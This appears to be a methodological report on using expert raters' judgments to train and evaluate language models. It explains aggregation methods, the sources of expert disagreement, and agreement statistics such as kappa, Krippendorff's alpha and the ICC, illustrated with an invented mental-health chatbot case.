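# Evaluating expert training data for AI when the experts disagree

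## Expert judgments as training data, and why experts disagree

Companies that build large language models pay doctors, lawyers, scientists and other specialists to judge what the models write. The companies use these judgments to train the next version of a model to produce more of what the specialists approved, and then to test that version. To check the judgments, a company usually gives the same piece of work to several people and measures how often they agree. This check works much better for questions with one right answer than for questions that two competent psychiatrists would answer differently, each for good reasons.

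In this report, a rater is a person who judges items, and an expert rater has a qualification in the relevant field. An item is one thing to judge, such as a model's answer, a pair of answers, or an answer and one criterion it should meet. Aggregation combines several raters' judgments of an item into one label or score.

### Four forms of expert judgment

Labels and scores are the simplest form of expert judgment. A label is a verdict from a short list, such as "acceptable" or "unacceptable", and a score places the answer on a scale. For example, in *Assessing the Quality of Mental Health Support in LLM Responses* (2026), two experts with psychiatric training used 500 counselling conversations to score nine language models' replies on six attributes.

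To give a preference, an expert reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. This is easier than scoring an answer because she doesn't need a fixed idea of what a 4 out of 5 means. But choosing the less bad of two poor answers leaves the same record as choosing the better of two good ones.

With a rubric, the expert writes down in advance the conditions that a good answer should meet, usually with a weight for each. Another person or an automatic judge (a language model that grades outputs) then checks answers against the list. Clinical psychologists and psychiatrists helped write the criteria for replies to users with symptoms of psychosis in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026). The people who applied the criteria were not specialists.

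Experts can agree on which criteria a reply meets and still score it differently, because they weight the criteria differently. Suppose one clinician's rubric for replies to distressed users gives 5 points for asking directly about suicide, 3 for naming a crisis line and 2 for avoiding a diagnosis. A reply that does everything except ask about suicide earns 5 points out of 10, or 0.50. If a second clinician thinks the question matters less and gives it 1 point, the same reply earns 5 out of 6, or 0.83.

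Finally, an expert can write an answer herself, and the developer can train a model to imitate it. The answer shows how one person would handle the case, but not whether a colleague would handle it differently. It also may not be the answer everyone prefers. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) compared therapists' written answers with those from language models. Both users and therapists rated the models' answers higher for clarity, respect and supportiveness, although the users still said they would rather have a human therapist.

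### From the clinician's screen to the reward model

In an invented case, a user writes to a chatbot at two in the morning that she no longer sees the point of anything. The chatbot answers with sympathy, gives the number of a crisis line and suggests that she call a friend, but it does not ask whether she is thinking of suicide. Five clinicians each see the exchange with the question "Is this reply acceptable?", buttons to accept or reject it, and a box for comments. Three accept the reply and two reject it.

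The developer now has five rows of data, each with a rater's identity, a verdict and perhaps a comment. Most training methods take one target per item, so the developer has to reduce the five rows to one. This is ordinary practice in testing too. *Toward a Human-Centered and Perspective-Aware Framework for Reproducible ML Evaluation* (Pandita and Homan, 2026) describes a convention of collecting three to five labels per item and using the most common one. The developer has four usual options.

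| Method | What enters the training set | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | "Accept", or 1 | The two rejections; a 3–2 item now looks like a 5–0 item |
| Averaging | 0.6 | Who rejected the reply, and why |
| Adjudication by a senior clinician | "Accept" or "reject", as she decides | The split, unless the developer stores it separately |
| Deletion for low agreement | Nothing | The exchange and all five judgments |

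Averaging keeps the most information here, because with two possible verdicts the average is the share of experts who accepted. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer, 2025) uses such shares to test models on contested questions. If three raters in five call a post intolerant, a model scores well by putting the probability near 60 per cent. The set of shares across the possible labels is called a label distribution, or a soft label when it is used as a training target. On a five-point scale, an average loses more information. Ratings of 4, 4, 4, 2 and 2 average 3.2, as do ratings of 3, 3, 3, 3 and 4, though only the first panel is divided.

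Majority voting does more damage when the same people are repeatedly outvoted. If these five clinicians judge 100 replies of this kind and split the same way every time, majority vote produces 100 acceptances and discards 200 of the 500 judgments that the developer paid for. Deleting the disputed replies instead leaves the model with no guidance on them, so it must extrapolate from easier cases. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) cites evidence that training only on high-agreement items wastes data and can make a model worse.

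Next the developer trains a reward model, which reads a conversation and a reply and returns a number *r* for the quality of the reply. A common recipe for accept-or-reject data turns *r* into a probability of acceptance, $p = 1/(1+e^{-r})$, and adjusts the reward model to reduce the loss

$$L = -\left[\,t \ln p + (1-t)\ln(1-p)\,\right],$$

where *t* is the target that aggregation produced. With majority vote, *t* = 1, and the loss keeps falling as *p* climbs towards certainty. With averaging, *t* = 0.6, and the loss is lowest at *p* = 0.6, where *r* = ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. A reply with a 95 per cent chance of acceptance would have an *r* of about 2.94. For preferences the same formula applies, with the difference between the two answers' scores in place of *r*. One item among thousands will not settle what the reward model does, but a consistent pattern will.

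In the last step, the developer trains the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly. This sequence is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) describes it, along with a variant that trains the chatbot on preferences directly. The paper also cites work in which about 1,000 well-chosen examples were enough to adapt a model to a specialised field. With so few examples, one adjudicator's habits can strongly affect the model.

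### Five reasons for a split

The three-to-two split doesn't show why the clinicians disagreed. *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (Basile, Fell and colleagues, 2021) traces disagreement to the annotator, the data and the context. A finer division into five sources is more useful for deciding how to handle a split, because the five call for different remedies.

The most obvious causes of disagreement are slips and fatigue. A clinician reviewing her two-hundredth reply of the day overlooks the crisis line in the last sentence and rejects the reply for lacking one. More care and shorter shifts remove this sort of disagreement. *Consistency is Key* (2023) proposes comparing how much raters agree with each other to each rater's self-consistency, which is how much she agrees with her own earlier judgments when she sees an item again. If the clinician reverses her verdict a week later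 without new information, her original rejection is weak evidence of a principled difference, though the reversal may also mean that she found the case close.

People who think alike can still disagree when their instructions are unclear. One rater might take "acceptable" to mean safe to send, and another, as good as a clinician would write. Anaesthesiologists have had the same problem with the short standard scale they use to grade patients' fitness. *ASA physical status classifications* found that their grades varied widely for four patients, and that the disagreement came from age, obesity, anaemia and an earlier heart attack. The study concluded that the scale was useful but imprecise. The remedy is to word the instructions better. Extra care does little, because each rater is already carefully applying the instructions as she understands them.

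Experts can also disagree because the item leaves out information. If one clinician pictures an adult who already sees a therapist and another pictures a fifteen-year-old alone in the house, they are in effect judging replies to two different people. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) observes that annotators rarely receive the context of their task, and a few lines of case history might bring these two clinicians into agreement. But the chatbot may not know the user's age or history either, and a panel that does know them is answering an easier question than the chatbot faced. Sometimes it is better to tell the clinicians to judge the reply as one written without that information.

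Even then, some uncertainty about the facts would remain. The clinicians may disagree about how likely this user is to harm herself, and nobody knows the answer. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinical judgment predicted suicide only marginally better than chance. Physical medicine has the same problem. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) reports a kappa of 0.25 for grading ovarian cancer slides and 0.29 for finding signs of ischaemia in recordings of brain activity. (Kappa measures agreement, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 no more than chance.) Slips and vague grading criteria may also contribute to figures that low. More information reduces uncertainty only where that information exists, and nobody can yet observe what a user will do next week.

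Lastly, the clinicians may hold different professional standards or values. One believes that any hint of hopelessness calls for a direct question about suicide, while her colleague believes that a chatbot should not open a risk assessment it cannot follow through, and should steer the user to people who can. They can read with equal care, picture the same user and put the risk at the same level, yet still judge the reply differently. Jafari and colleagues found standards of roughly this kind behind the split among three psychiatrists. Clearer instructions would change the recorded judgments, but not necessarily the standards behind them. If the instructions say "reject any reply that does not ask about suicide", all five clinicians will probably reject the reply, though three of them will still think it was fine.

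A disagreement is a defensible difference if each side's judgment would stand up to review by competent peers. An item is contested if competent experts would still split on it after the developer has corrected errors and supplied missing information. Contested items readily arise from differences of standard and from uncertainty that nobody can resolve. But a single split may have several causes. For example, one of the two rejections could be a slip and the other a matter of principle. In *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) warn of circular reasoning, in which people take disagreement as proof that a task is subjective and then use that supposed subjectivity to explain the disagreement.

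### One truth or several

The older tradition treats every disagreement between experts as error. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) deals with patient records, where several observers may record the same fact differently. Its model assumes that each patient has one true response, which nobody sees directly, so it cannot represent a patient for whom two answers are right. The method estimates the true responses, uses them to estimate how often each observer errs, then uses those error rates to improve the estimated responses, and repeats these steps until the estimates stop changing much. The error rates can also be used to grade raters.

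Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, argued against that assumption. They had asked people to mark the relation between two medical terms in a sentence. One sentence called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus, and everyone marked "treats". Another reported that, with antibiotics scarce, wartime authorities used DDT against the insects that spread typhus. The raters disagreed about this one because a reader can infer that antibiotics treat typhus, although the sentence never quite states it. Their disagreement was information about the sentence that a majority vote would have discarded. Even medical experts agreed with one another on only 30 per cent of the sentences.

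Aroyo and Welty drew two further conclusions that need more caution. They reported that experts did no better than a crowd of lay workers, with the experts averaging 0.79 accuracy and the crowd 0.81. But the experts did better on seven of the twelve relations. They scored 0.31 against the crowd's 0.87 on one relation, "associated with", and without it the experts would average 0.84 and the crowd 0.80. Aroyo and Welty's other claim, that outside mathematics truth is entirely relative, goes well beyond a finding about vague sentences. A reply that describes a lethal dose as safe is wrong however the panel votes. Their own method still allows for error, since it marks a worker as low quality if he constantly disagrees with the crowd and rarely agrees with any other worker.

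Plank gave the phenomenon its current name, human label variation, and distinguished variation from error more firmly. She prefers "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold. The term covers only plausible differences between people giving their best judgment, so attention slips count as errors. In her view, a single label makes sense for whether an image contains a bird, but often not for whether a comment is toxic. She asks researchers to release each annotator's labels and concedes that little research has addressed how to tell errors from real variation.

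Researchers who call themselves perspectivists turned this into a programme for building datasets. Basile, Federico Cabitza and colleagues distinguish a weak form from a strong one. Weak perspectivism gathers many opinions on each item and then reduces them to one label, while strong perspectivism keeps all the labels through training and testing. For the five clinicians, the weak form could still produce "accept", while the strong form would keep both rejections. Practice seems to have changed slowly. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026), reviewing data annotation research from 2020 to 2025, still describe a "consensus trap" in which the field treats human disagreement as technical noise.

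### The case for a single standard

A developer still has reason to use the majority vote, because much disagreement is error and voting is good at removing error. Suppose each of the five clinicians is right 80 per cent of the time, their errors are independent, and acceptable and unacceptable replies are equally common. The majority is then right on about 94 per cent of items, and even when the vote splits three to two, it is right 80 per cent of the time. Under these assumptions, a developer who kept every dissenting vote would mostly be preserving mistakes. But the calculation depends on each item having a right answer and on errors being independent. Errors are not independent if three of the clinicians trained under the same teacher and share a blind spot.

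The stronger consideration, to my mind's eye of any product team, is consistency.

Whether a chatbot asks a user about suicide should not depend on which clinicians rated the training examples. Someone has to decide what the chatbot should do, and the training data should then reflect that decision.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) state this position most clearly in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. They call annotation descriptive when raters give their own views, and prescriptive when raters apply one view set out in the guidelines. Under the prescriptive approach, each disagreement shows that something needs fixing, because either a rater misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were inadequate. Written guidelines also let outsiders see which view the developer chose and object to it.

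To show the contrast, they had three groups of 20 annotators label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The group giving their personal views reached a kappa of 0.20, the group with detailed guidelines reached 0.78, and a control group with only a short definition of hate speech reached 0.15. The detail in the guidelines therefore seems to have produced the agreement. The posts were not clinical cases, but the non-specialists in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* also reached substantial agreement once they had clinicians' criteria to apply.

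High agreement of this kind is evidence that raters followed the guidelines, but it doesn't show that the guidelines were right. The developer still has to choose between the clinician who wants the direct question and the one who does not. Röttger and colleagues consider neither approach better in itself, whether raters apply a fixed standard or give their own views. They criticize datasets whose makers never chose, because these neither record a range of beliefs in usable form nor apply one belief consistently. Agreement is a useful, though noisy, measure of data quality when raters apply a fixed standard, but when they give their own views it can at best measure how subjective the task is.

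## Computing agreement and reading the result

The simplest measure of agreement is percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. With more raters, it is the share of pairs of raters who match, averaged over the items. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017) gives a formula which, for a single item, comes to

$$\frac{\sum_k R_k(R_k-1)}{R(R-1)},$$

where *R* is the number of raters and $R_k$ is the number who chose answer *k*. For the five clinicians who split three to two over the reply to the distressed user, this gives (3×2 + 2×1)/(5×4), or 40 per cent. A four-to-one split gives 60 per cent.

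Raters sometimes agree by chance, and percent agreement does not correct for this. *Beyond kappa* (1999), a review of agreement measures, calls percent agreement clearly inadequate for that reason. If two clinicians each accepted 90 per cent of replies at random, they would still agree on about 82 per cent, since 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

Cohen's kappa corrects for luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

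Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement, and $P_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater accepted items at random but at her own overall rate. Kappa is therefore the fraction of the possible improvement over chance that the raters achieved. It is negative when they agree less often than expected by chance. It suits two raters who sort items into unordered categories.

### Two sets of replies with 86 per cent agreement

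Suppose two clinicians judge 100 replies from a good chatbot and 100 from a mediocre one. They agree on 86 replies in each set.

| | Good chatbot | Mediocre chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 85 | 43 |
| Both reject | 1 | 43 |
| Only the first clinician accepts | 7 | 7 |
| Only the second clinician accepts | 7 | 7 |
| Percent agreement | 86% | 86% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 85.3% | 50% |
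| **Kappa** | **0.05** | **0.72** |

For the good chatbot, each clinician accepts 92 replies, so chance agreement is 0.92² + 0.08² = 0.8528. The clinicians' actual agreement exceeds this by 0.0072 out of a possible 0.1472, which makes kappa 0.05. For the mediocre chatbot, each accepts 50, so chance agreement is 0.5. Their actual agreement exceeds this by 0.36 out of a possible 0.5, which makes kappa 0.72. *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa* calls this the kappa paradox, or base rate problem, in which kappa falls as acceptances and rejections become unbalanced, even if percent agreement stays the same.

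The low kappa is still a warning, because when one clinician rejects a reply from the good chatbot, the other also rejects it only one time in eight. A developer can show this by reporting agreement separately for each verdict, as *Evaluating implementation of the Transparency and Openness Promotion (TOP) guidelines* plans to do for ratings of journal policies. Agreement on rejections is twice the number of joint rejections, divided by the two clinicians' rejections added together. For the good chatbot, that is 2/16, or 12.5 per cent, while agreement on acceptances is 170/184, or 92 per cent. If most answers in a training set pass, the developer can have high overall agreement and still know very little about which answers are bad.

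A low kappa doesn't show that the raters are poor, because kappa also depends on how many of the replies are good. Suppose each clinician is right 90 per cent of the time, on good and bad replies alike, and their errors are independent. If half the replies are good, kappa is 0.64. If 95 per cent are good, it drops to 0.25, although the clinicians agree on 82 per cent of replies in both cases. So as a chatbot improves, its raters' kappa will tend to fall even if their accuracy doesn't change.

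With so few rejections, kappa also depends on a handful of items. If the clinicians had both rejected two of the 85 replies they both accepted, kappa for the good chatbot would rise from 0.05 to 0.22. If the first clinician had accepted all 14 replies they split on and the second had rejected them, kappa would rise to 0.11, even though the second clinician would then be systematically stricter.

In *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa*, Gwet cites two 1990 papers by Feinstein and Cicchetti on kappa's unduly low values and notes that statisticians have developed alternatives to avoid them. One alternative, AC1, takes chance agreement on a yes-or-no question to be 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the average share of acceptances. For the good chatbot, chance agreement is 0.147 and AC1 is 0.84. A developer could therefore correctly report either a kappa of 0.05 or an AC1 of 0.84 for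 the same 100 replies. AC1 is reasonable for someone who wants to know whether two clinicians will usually give the same verdict, but the 12.5 per cent is the relevant figure for someone who needs to catch the bad replies.

### Larger panels, scales and missing answers

Cohen's kappa handles two raters, and an extension called Fleiss' kappa handles a fixed number of raters per item. Expert panels are often untidier than that, with three people judging one item and five the next. Krippendorff's alpha copes with this, and with ordered scales:

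$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

$D_o$ is the average distance between two judgments of the same item, and $D_e$ is the average distance between any two judgments drawn from the whole pool. The analyst chooses the distance. For plain verdicts, a match counts 0 and a mismatch counts 1. For scores, the usual choice is the squared difference, so a 4 against a 5 costs 1 and a 1 against a 5 costs 16. (Weighted kappa does something similar for two raters, though with squared differences it can come out high even when exact matches are rare.)

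Unbalanced data affects alpha in the same way. The pool for the good chatbot holds 184 acceptances and 16 rejections, so $D_e$ is 0.148. $D_o$ is 0.14, so alpha is again 0.05.

Alpha can leave out missing judgments, but only if the analyst has recorded them as missing. Ohman and Koufakou (2026), in *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation*, had three research assistants mark the emotions in 1,677 sentences of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. Alpha ranged from 0.09 to 0.28, depending on the emotion. One of the three had marked an emotion in only 184 sentences. When the researchers counted her blanks as "no emotion", her agreement with each colleague on which emotions were present was about 0.08. On the 184 sentences she had labelled, it was between 0.38 and 0.40, not far below the 0.49 between her colleagues on the same sentences. Blanks in rubrics can cause the same problem.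 If a cardiologist skips a psychiatric criterion because it is outside her field, a spreadsheet that turns the blank into "not met" will create a false disagreement.

### Agreement between scores

For numerical scores, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. It asks how much of the variation in the scores comes from real differences between the items. In a design where every rater scores every item, ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, split the variance into three parts. One part, $\sigma_s^2$, comes from the items, because some replies are better than others. Another, $\sigma_r^2$, comes from some raters being stricter than others across the board. The remainder, $\sigma_{sr}^2$, mixes random error with particular raters' reactions to particular items. This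 gives two versions of the ICC for a single rater:

$$\text{ICC (absolute agreement)} = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_r^2 + \sigma_{sr}^2}, \qquad \text{ICC (consistency)} = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_{sr}^2}.$$

The consistency version ignores differences in strictness. Suppose one clinician scores four replies 2, 3, 4 and 5, and her colleague scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4. The item variance is 1.67, the rater variance is 0.5, and the residual variance is 0. Consistency is therefore 1, while absolute agreement is 1.67/(1.67 + 0.5), or 0.77.

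The version that matters depends on how the developer uses the scores. If it only needs to find the best reply, the constant gap is harmless. If a reply needs a 3 to pass, the first clinician passes three of the four and her colleague passes two. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* draws the same distinction between ranking faces and selecting those above a fixed score. It also notes that Cronbach's alpha, another common reliability statistic, measures only consistency.

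Consistency is also a poor guide when different raters see different items, as is common in large projects. If the strict clinician scores one batch and the lenient one scores another, a reply's score depends partly on which batch it was in.

Like kappa, the ICC depends on the items as well as the raters. If the item variance is 1 and the rater-related variance totals 0.5, the ICC for absolute agreement is 0.67. If the developer then keeps only replies of similar quality and the item variance falls to 0.25, the same raters get an ICC of 0.33.

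### Where the thresholds come from

A published coefficient usually comes with an adjective such as "moderate" or "excellent". The adjectives for kappa mostly come from a 1977 paper by Landis and Koch, who described their cut-offs as arbitrary and offered them as benchmarks for discussing an example. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* lists these alongside a slightly different scale that Altman published in 1991, and comments that what counts as good agreement depends on the use. A kappa of 0.15 is "slight" on Landis and Koch's scale and "poor" on Altman's. For alpha, Krippendorff suggested 0.80 for firm conclusions and 0.667 for tentative ones.

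The cut-offs for the ICC also come from several sources. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, give 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 as a rule of thumb, but say that no standard values for acceptable reliability exist. Their conditions, which are easy to miss when quoting the numbers, include at least 30 varied items and at least three raters. They also apply the cut-offs to the confidence interval rather than the estimate. In their example, an ICC of 0.932 with an interval from 0.879 to 0.965 counts as "good to excellent", although 0.932 alone would be "excellent". *Systematic CT evaluation of reduction and hardware positioning*, a study of how surgeons grade scans of repaired heel fractures, uses Cicchetti's cut-offs of 0.40, 0.60 and 0.75. An ICC of 0.45 is "fair" by that scheme but "poor" by Koo and Li's.

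| Measure | Data it suits | Usual thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Any verdicts, as a first look | None in general use |
| Cohen's kappa | Two raters, unordered categories | 0.41 moderate, 0.61 substantial, 0.81 almost perfect (Landis and Koch) |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of raters, categories or scales, gaps allowed | 0.667 tentative, 0.80 firm (Krippendorff) |
| ICC | Numerical scores | 0.5 moderate, 0.75 good, 0.9 excellent (Koo and Li) |

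None of these numbers is based on how good labels must be to train a language model. A developer who deletes every batch with a kappa below 0.61 is following a convention, and will delete more batches from chatbots whose answers mostly pass.

### When two experts out of three agree

Percent agreement and a coefficient can give very different impressions of the same expert judgments. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), researchers wanted a human benchmark for language models that assess cancer research. For each of 24 papers on whether a virus resembling one found in mice causes breast cancer in humans, three experts from a pool of seven answered multiple-choice questions. At least two of the three gave the same answer on 310 of 336 questions (92.26 per cent), but Krippendorff's alpha for the same questions was 0.34.

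Agreement between two out of three experts is a very weak standard. On a yes-or-no question, at least two of the three must agree. With three options and experts who pick at random, at least two will still match 78 per cent of the time. Chance agreement is even higher when some options are more popular than others. Suppose each expert independently picks the first option 70 per cent of the time, the second 20 per cent and the third 10 per cent, whatever the paper says. All three will differ on only 8.4 per cent of questions (6 × 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.1), so they will reach two-out-of-three consensus on almost 92 per cent. These shares are invented, but they show that experts could reach a figure like 92.26 per cent without reading the papers.

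The standard also counts a two-to-one split as a success, although only one of the three pairs agrees. Given the study's median and quartiles, pairs of experts must have agreed on between about 64 and 81 per cent of questions, which is respectable but well below 92 per cent.

The researchers dropped alpha because, with only three or four raters per question, one different answer could move it a lot without reflecting the broader trend. They replaced it with the share of matching pairs on each question. Their concern about alpha was reasonable, since lopsided answers can also lower it, as happened with the good chatbot's replies. But the share of matching pairs doesn't correct for chance, so someone reading it alone cannot tell how much of the agreement came from one option being popular. Readers need both figures, which the researchers did report.

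The study's breakdown of the three-way splits is more useful than either summary. Six of the 26 splits concerned whether a sample was large enough, five concerned whether the findings applied to African populations, and 15 concerned criteria for deciding that a microbe causes cancer. Experts directly contradicted each other on only four questions in the whole set, for example when one concluded that the results supported a causal role and another that they refuted it.

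### Why averaging always seems to help

A developer with a disappointing ICC can buy more ratings per item and average them. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the improvement, and it follows from the definition of the ICC. Let $\sigma_e^2$ be all the variance that comes from the raters. The reliability of one rater is

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_e^2}.$$

Now average *k* raters. The differences between items stay as they were. If the raters' errors are independent and equally large, the variance of their average error is $\sigma_e^2/k$, so

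$$\rho_k = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_e^2/k} = \frac{k\sigma_s^2}{k\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_e^2}.$$

Dividing the top and bottom by the total variance, $\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_e^2$, turns $\sigma_s^2$ into $\rho$ and $\sigma_e^2$ into $1-\rho$. The result is

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}.$$

When $\rho$ is between 0 and 1, $\rho_k$ increases with *k*. A single-rater ICC of 0.25 becomes 0.50 with three raters, 0.75 with nine and 0.90 with 27. Adding raters therefore moves the ICC from poor to the threshold of excellent on Koo and Li's scale without improving any rater's judgment.

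Published ratings follow the formula closely. In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, three raters scored language models' answers to questions about recovery from back surgery. The ICC for accuracy was 0.250 for one rater and 0.500 for the average of three, and for patient safety it was 0.246 and 0.494. In *A critical appraisal of guidelines and recommendations*, four reviewers scored guidelines for treating a disease of the blood vessels. The ICC was 0.73 for one reviewer and 0.91 for the average of four. The paper describes the first as substantial and the second as almost perfect, although both come from the same scores. Koo and Li advise choosing the version that matches how people will use the ratings. If each training example will carry one expert's score, the developer should report the single-rater ICC.

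The derivation assumes that each rater's score is the item's true score plus an independent error, and that it makes no difference which rater supplied it. Experts who disagree on principle do not fit this assumption. Suppose half of a panel of clinicians gives 2 out of 5 to a reply that fails to ask about suicide, while the other half gives it 5. The average is 3.5. Adding a thousand more clinicians in the same proportions would leave the average at 3.5 with a tiny margin of error, even though none of them would give the reply that score.

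Something like this may have happened in *Development of a Performance Monitoring Instrument for Rating Explosives Search Dog Performance*, in which 15 raters scored how well dogs searched for explosives. For the trait "control", the average of all the raters had an ICC of 0.752, above the study's cut-off of 0.7 for good reliability. A single rater had an ICC of 0.168, and the correlations between pairs of raters ran from −0.659 to 0.717, so at least two raters put the dogs in roughly opposite orders. Some of that spread could be chance, but a reader who saw only the average ICC would not know about it.

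Averaging also doesn't remove mistakes that all the raters share, however large the panel. The ICC can even count these mistakes as quality, because $\sigma_s^2$ includes whatever the raters' scores have in common.

### Agreement on the wrong answer

Checking whether a panel is right requires an answer from outside the panel. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tests tools that detect made-up references in scientific papers, so its labels could be checked against bibliographic databases. The dataset originally labelled some real papers as fabricated, and an audit against those databases corrected the labels. To test whether independent raters would have caught these mistakes, the researchers gave 132 references to three language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of these references, 80 were documented fabrications and 52 were real papers whose labels the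 audit had corrected.

The majority vote was right on 97.5 per cent of the fabrications and 32.7 per cent of the real papers. A developer who trained a model on the majority labels would have taught it that 35 of the 52 real papers were fake. The best rater, DeepSeek, was right on 87 per cent of the 132 references, compared with 72 per cent for the majority vote. The advantage of voting depends on independent errors, and these models tended to err in the same direction.

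The 52 papers were in the test because an earlier process had mislabelled them, and the researchers counted "uncertain" as "fabricated", so the 32.7 per cent does not estimate how models do on ordinary references. Overall agreement was low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.24, so a routine check would have raised doubts about the panel. But it would not have shown that the unreliable votes were mainly those calling a paper fake.

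Language models can also agree with each other much more than people do. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), two leading models from different vendors reached a kappa of 0.60 on judgments where two humans reached 0.17. Ohman and Koufakou warn that human annotators, too, can consistently agree on the wrong label.

### What to report

A report should start with the raw counts, because readers can recompute most agreement statistics from them. For the good chatbot, two clinicians judged the same 100 replies. Both accepted 85, both rejected one, and each accepted seven that the other rejected. The report should then give agreement as 86 per cent overall, 92 per cent on acceptances and 12.5 per cent on rejections. It should also give kappa with its 95 per cent confidence interval, which runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.3 by the usual large-sample formula. Most people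 who saw an interval that wide would not draw conclusions about the clinicians.

The report should also explain how the developer chose the items, how many raters saw each one, and what happened to blank answers. For scores, it should state whether the ICC measures absolute agreement or consistency, whether it describes one rater or an average, and whether the results apply only to these raters or also to others like them. If the developer uses averages, the report should also give the single-rater figure and the range of agreement between pairs of raters, because that range may be the first sign of a split panel.

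Finally, the report should give the panel's accuracy on any items whose answers the developer can check independently, broken down by kind of answer. For example, the developer can check a drug dose in a chatbot's reply against a formulary, but cannot look up whether the reply should have asked about suicide.

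## How instructions and filters produce surface agreement

Surface agreement is agreement that comes from instructions, filters, incentives or shared shortcuts rather than from the same considered judgment. A developer's choice of items and instructions can change an agreement figure a lot without changing any expert's mind. For example, the five clinicians split three to two over the reply to the distressed user. The developer could remove this disagreement from the data by replacing the question with one that has a checkable answer, telling the clinicians which verdict it wants, or deleting the item, but they would still disagree about the reply.

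Each of these steps also removes real mistakes, so developers have good reasons to use them, but it is hard to tell what else they remove.

### Choosing questions with checkable answers

Filtering starts with the choice of tasks. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) explain in *ConRub-Med* that developers like mathematics and programming because a computer can easily check each answer, so a model can learn from a huge number of attempts without a person looking at any of them. Many medical questions can't be checked this way, because an answer may be incomplete, or correct except for one dangerous sentence.

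A developer who keeps only checkable questions will see very high agreement, but the training set will lack much of what makes professional work hard. Two lawyers can settle an appeal deadline by looking it up, but they may well disagree about whether asking for summary judgment is a good strategy. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a set of legal and financial tasks from the data company Scale AI, lists both kinds of question among its examples.

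Some evidence suggests that the checkable version of a task can mislead. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) cite research in which leading models did far worse on clinical cases when they had to write an answer than when they picked one from a list. But that finding is about testing, and to learn what a model loses by training only on checkable questions, a developer would have to test it on the questions left out of training.

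Narrowing a question can also improve it. Akyürek and colleagues encouraged their experts to hint at the relevant jurisdiction when writing questions, partly to make the rubrics less subjective. If one lawyer has Texas in mind and another has France, we learn little about the law from their disagreement, and naming the place removes it without losing useful information.

### Criteria that most readers would apply alike

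A developer can also keep the open-ended question and seek agreement on the grading criteria instead, as Akyürek and colleagues did. Their 182 professionals wrote 1,100 tasks, each with a rubric of 10 to 30 criteria weighted between −10 and 10. Every criterion had to be either true or false of an answer, and objective, meaning that most readers should agree on whether the answer met it. A second expert reviewed and edited each task, and an automated check was used to find criteria that broke the rules. Finally, an independent expert marked each finished criterion "agree" or "disagree", and 93.9 per cent were marked "agree".

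The reviewers behind the 93.9 per cent figure were judging whether a criterion was well constructed, accurate and relevant, after other people had already worked to make it so. An expert can approve a criterion that she would never have thought of writing. The figure also leaves more room for dispute than it seems to, because the median legal rubric has 17 criteria. If each had an independent 93.9 per cent chance of approval, only about a third of rubrics that long would get through without an objection.

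Agreement was also less impressive when experts applied the criteria. Two experts graded models' answers to 101 tasks, deciding whether each criterion was present, and reached a kappa of 0.589, which is "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale. The 93.9 per cent is not corrected for chance, so the two numbers are not directly comparable. Evidently, two experts can still disagree even under a rule that most readers should agree.

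The objectivity rule has a subtler effect, as one of the finance rubrics shows. The task is to explain how a bank can keep enough liquid assets through a market shock. One criterion, with the maximum weight of 10, requires at least three numerical early warning triggers. Graders can easily agree on how many triggers an answer contains, but a treasurer might reasonably think that two good ones are enough, or that other parts of the answer matter more. The author made both judgments when she wrote the criterion, and graders who agree on the count may not agree with her on either.

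In return, the rule gives the developer criteria that an automatic judge can apply at scale, and it shows which part of an answer failed. But it probably excludes criteria such as "the advice suits this client's appetite for risk", which professionals care about but may apply differently. Akyürek and colleagues don't report how many criteria their experts dropped or reworded to satisfy the rule, so the size of the loss is unknown.

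### Deleting the items that split

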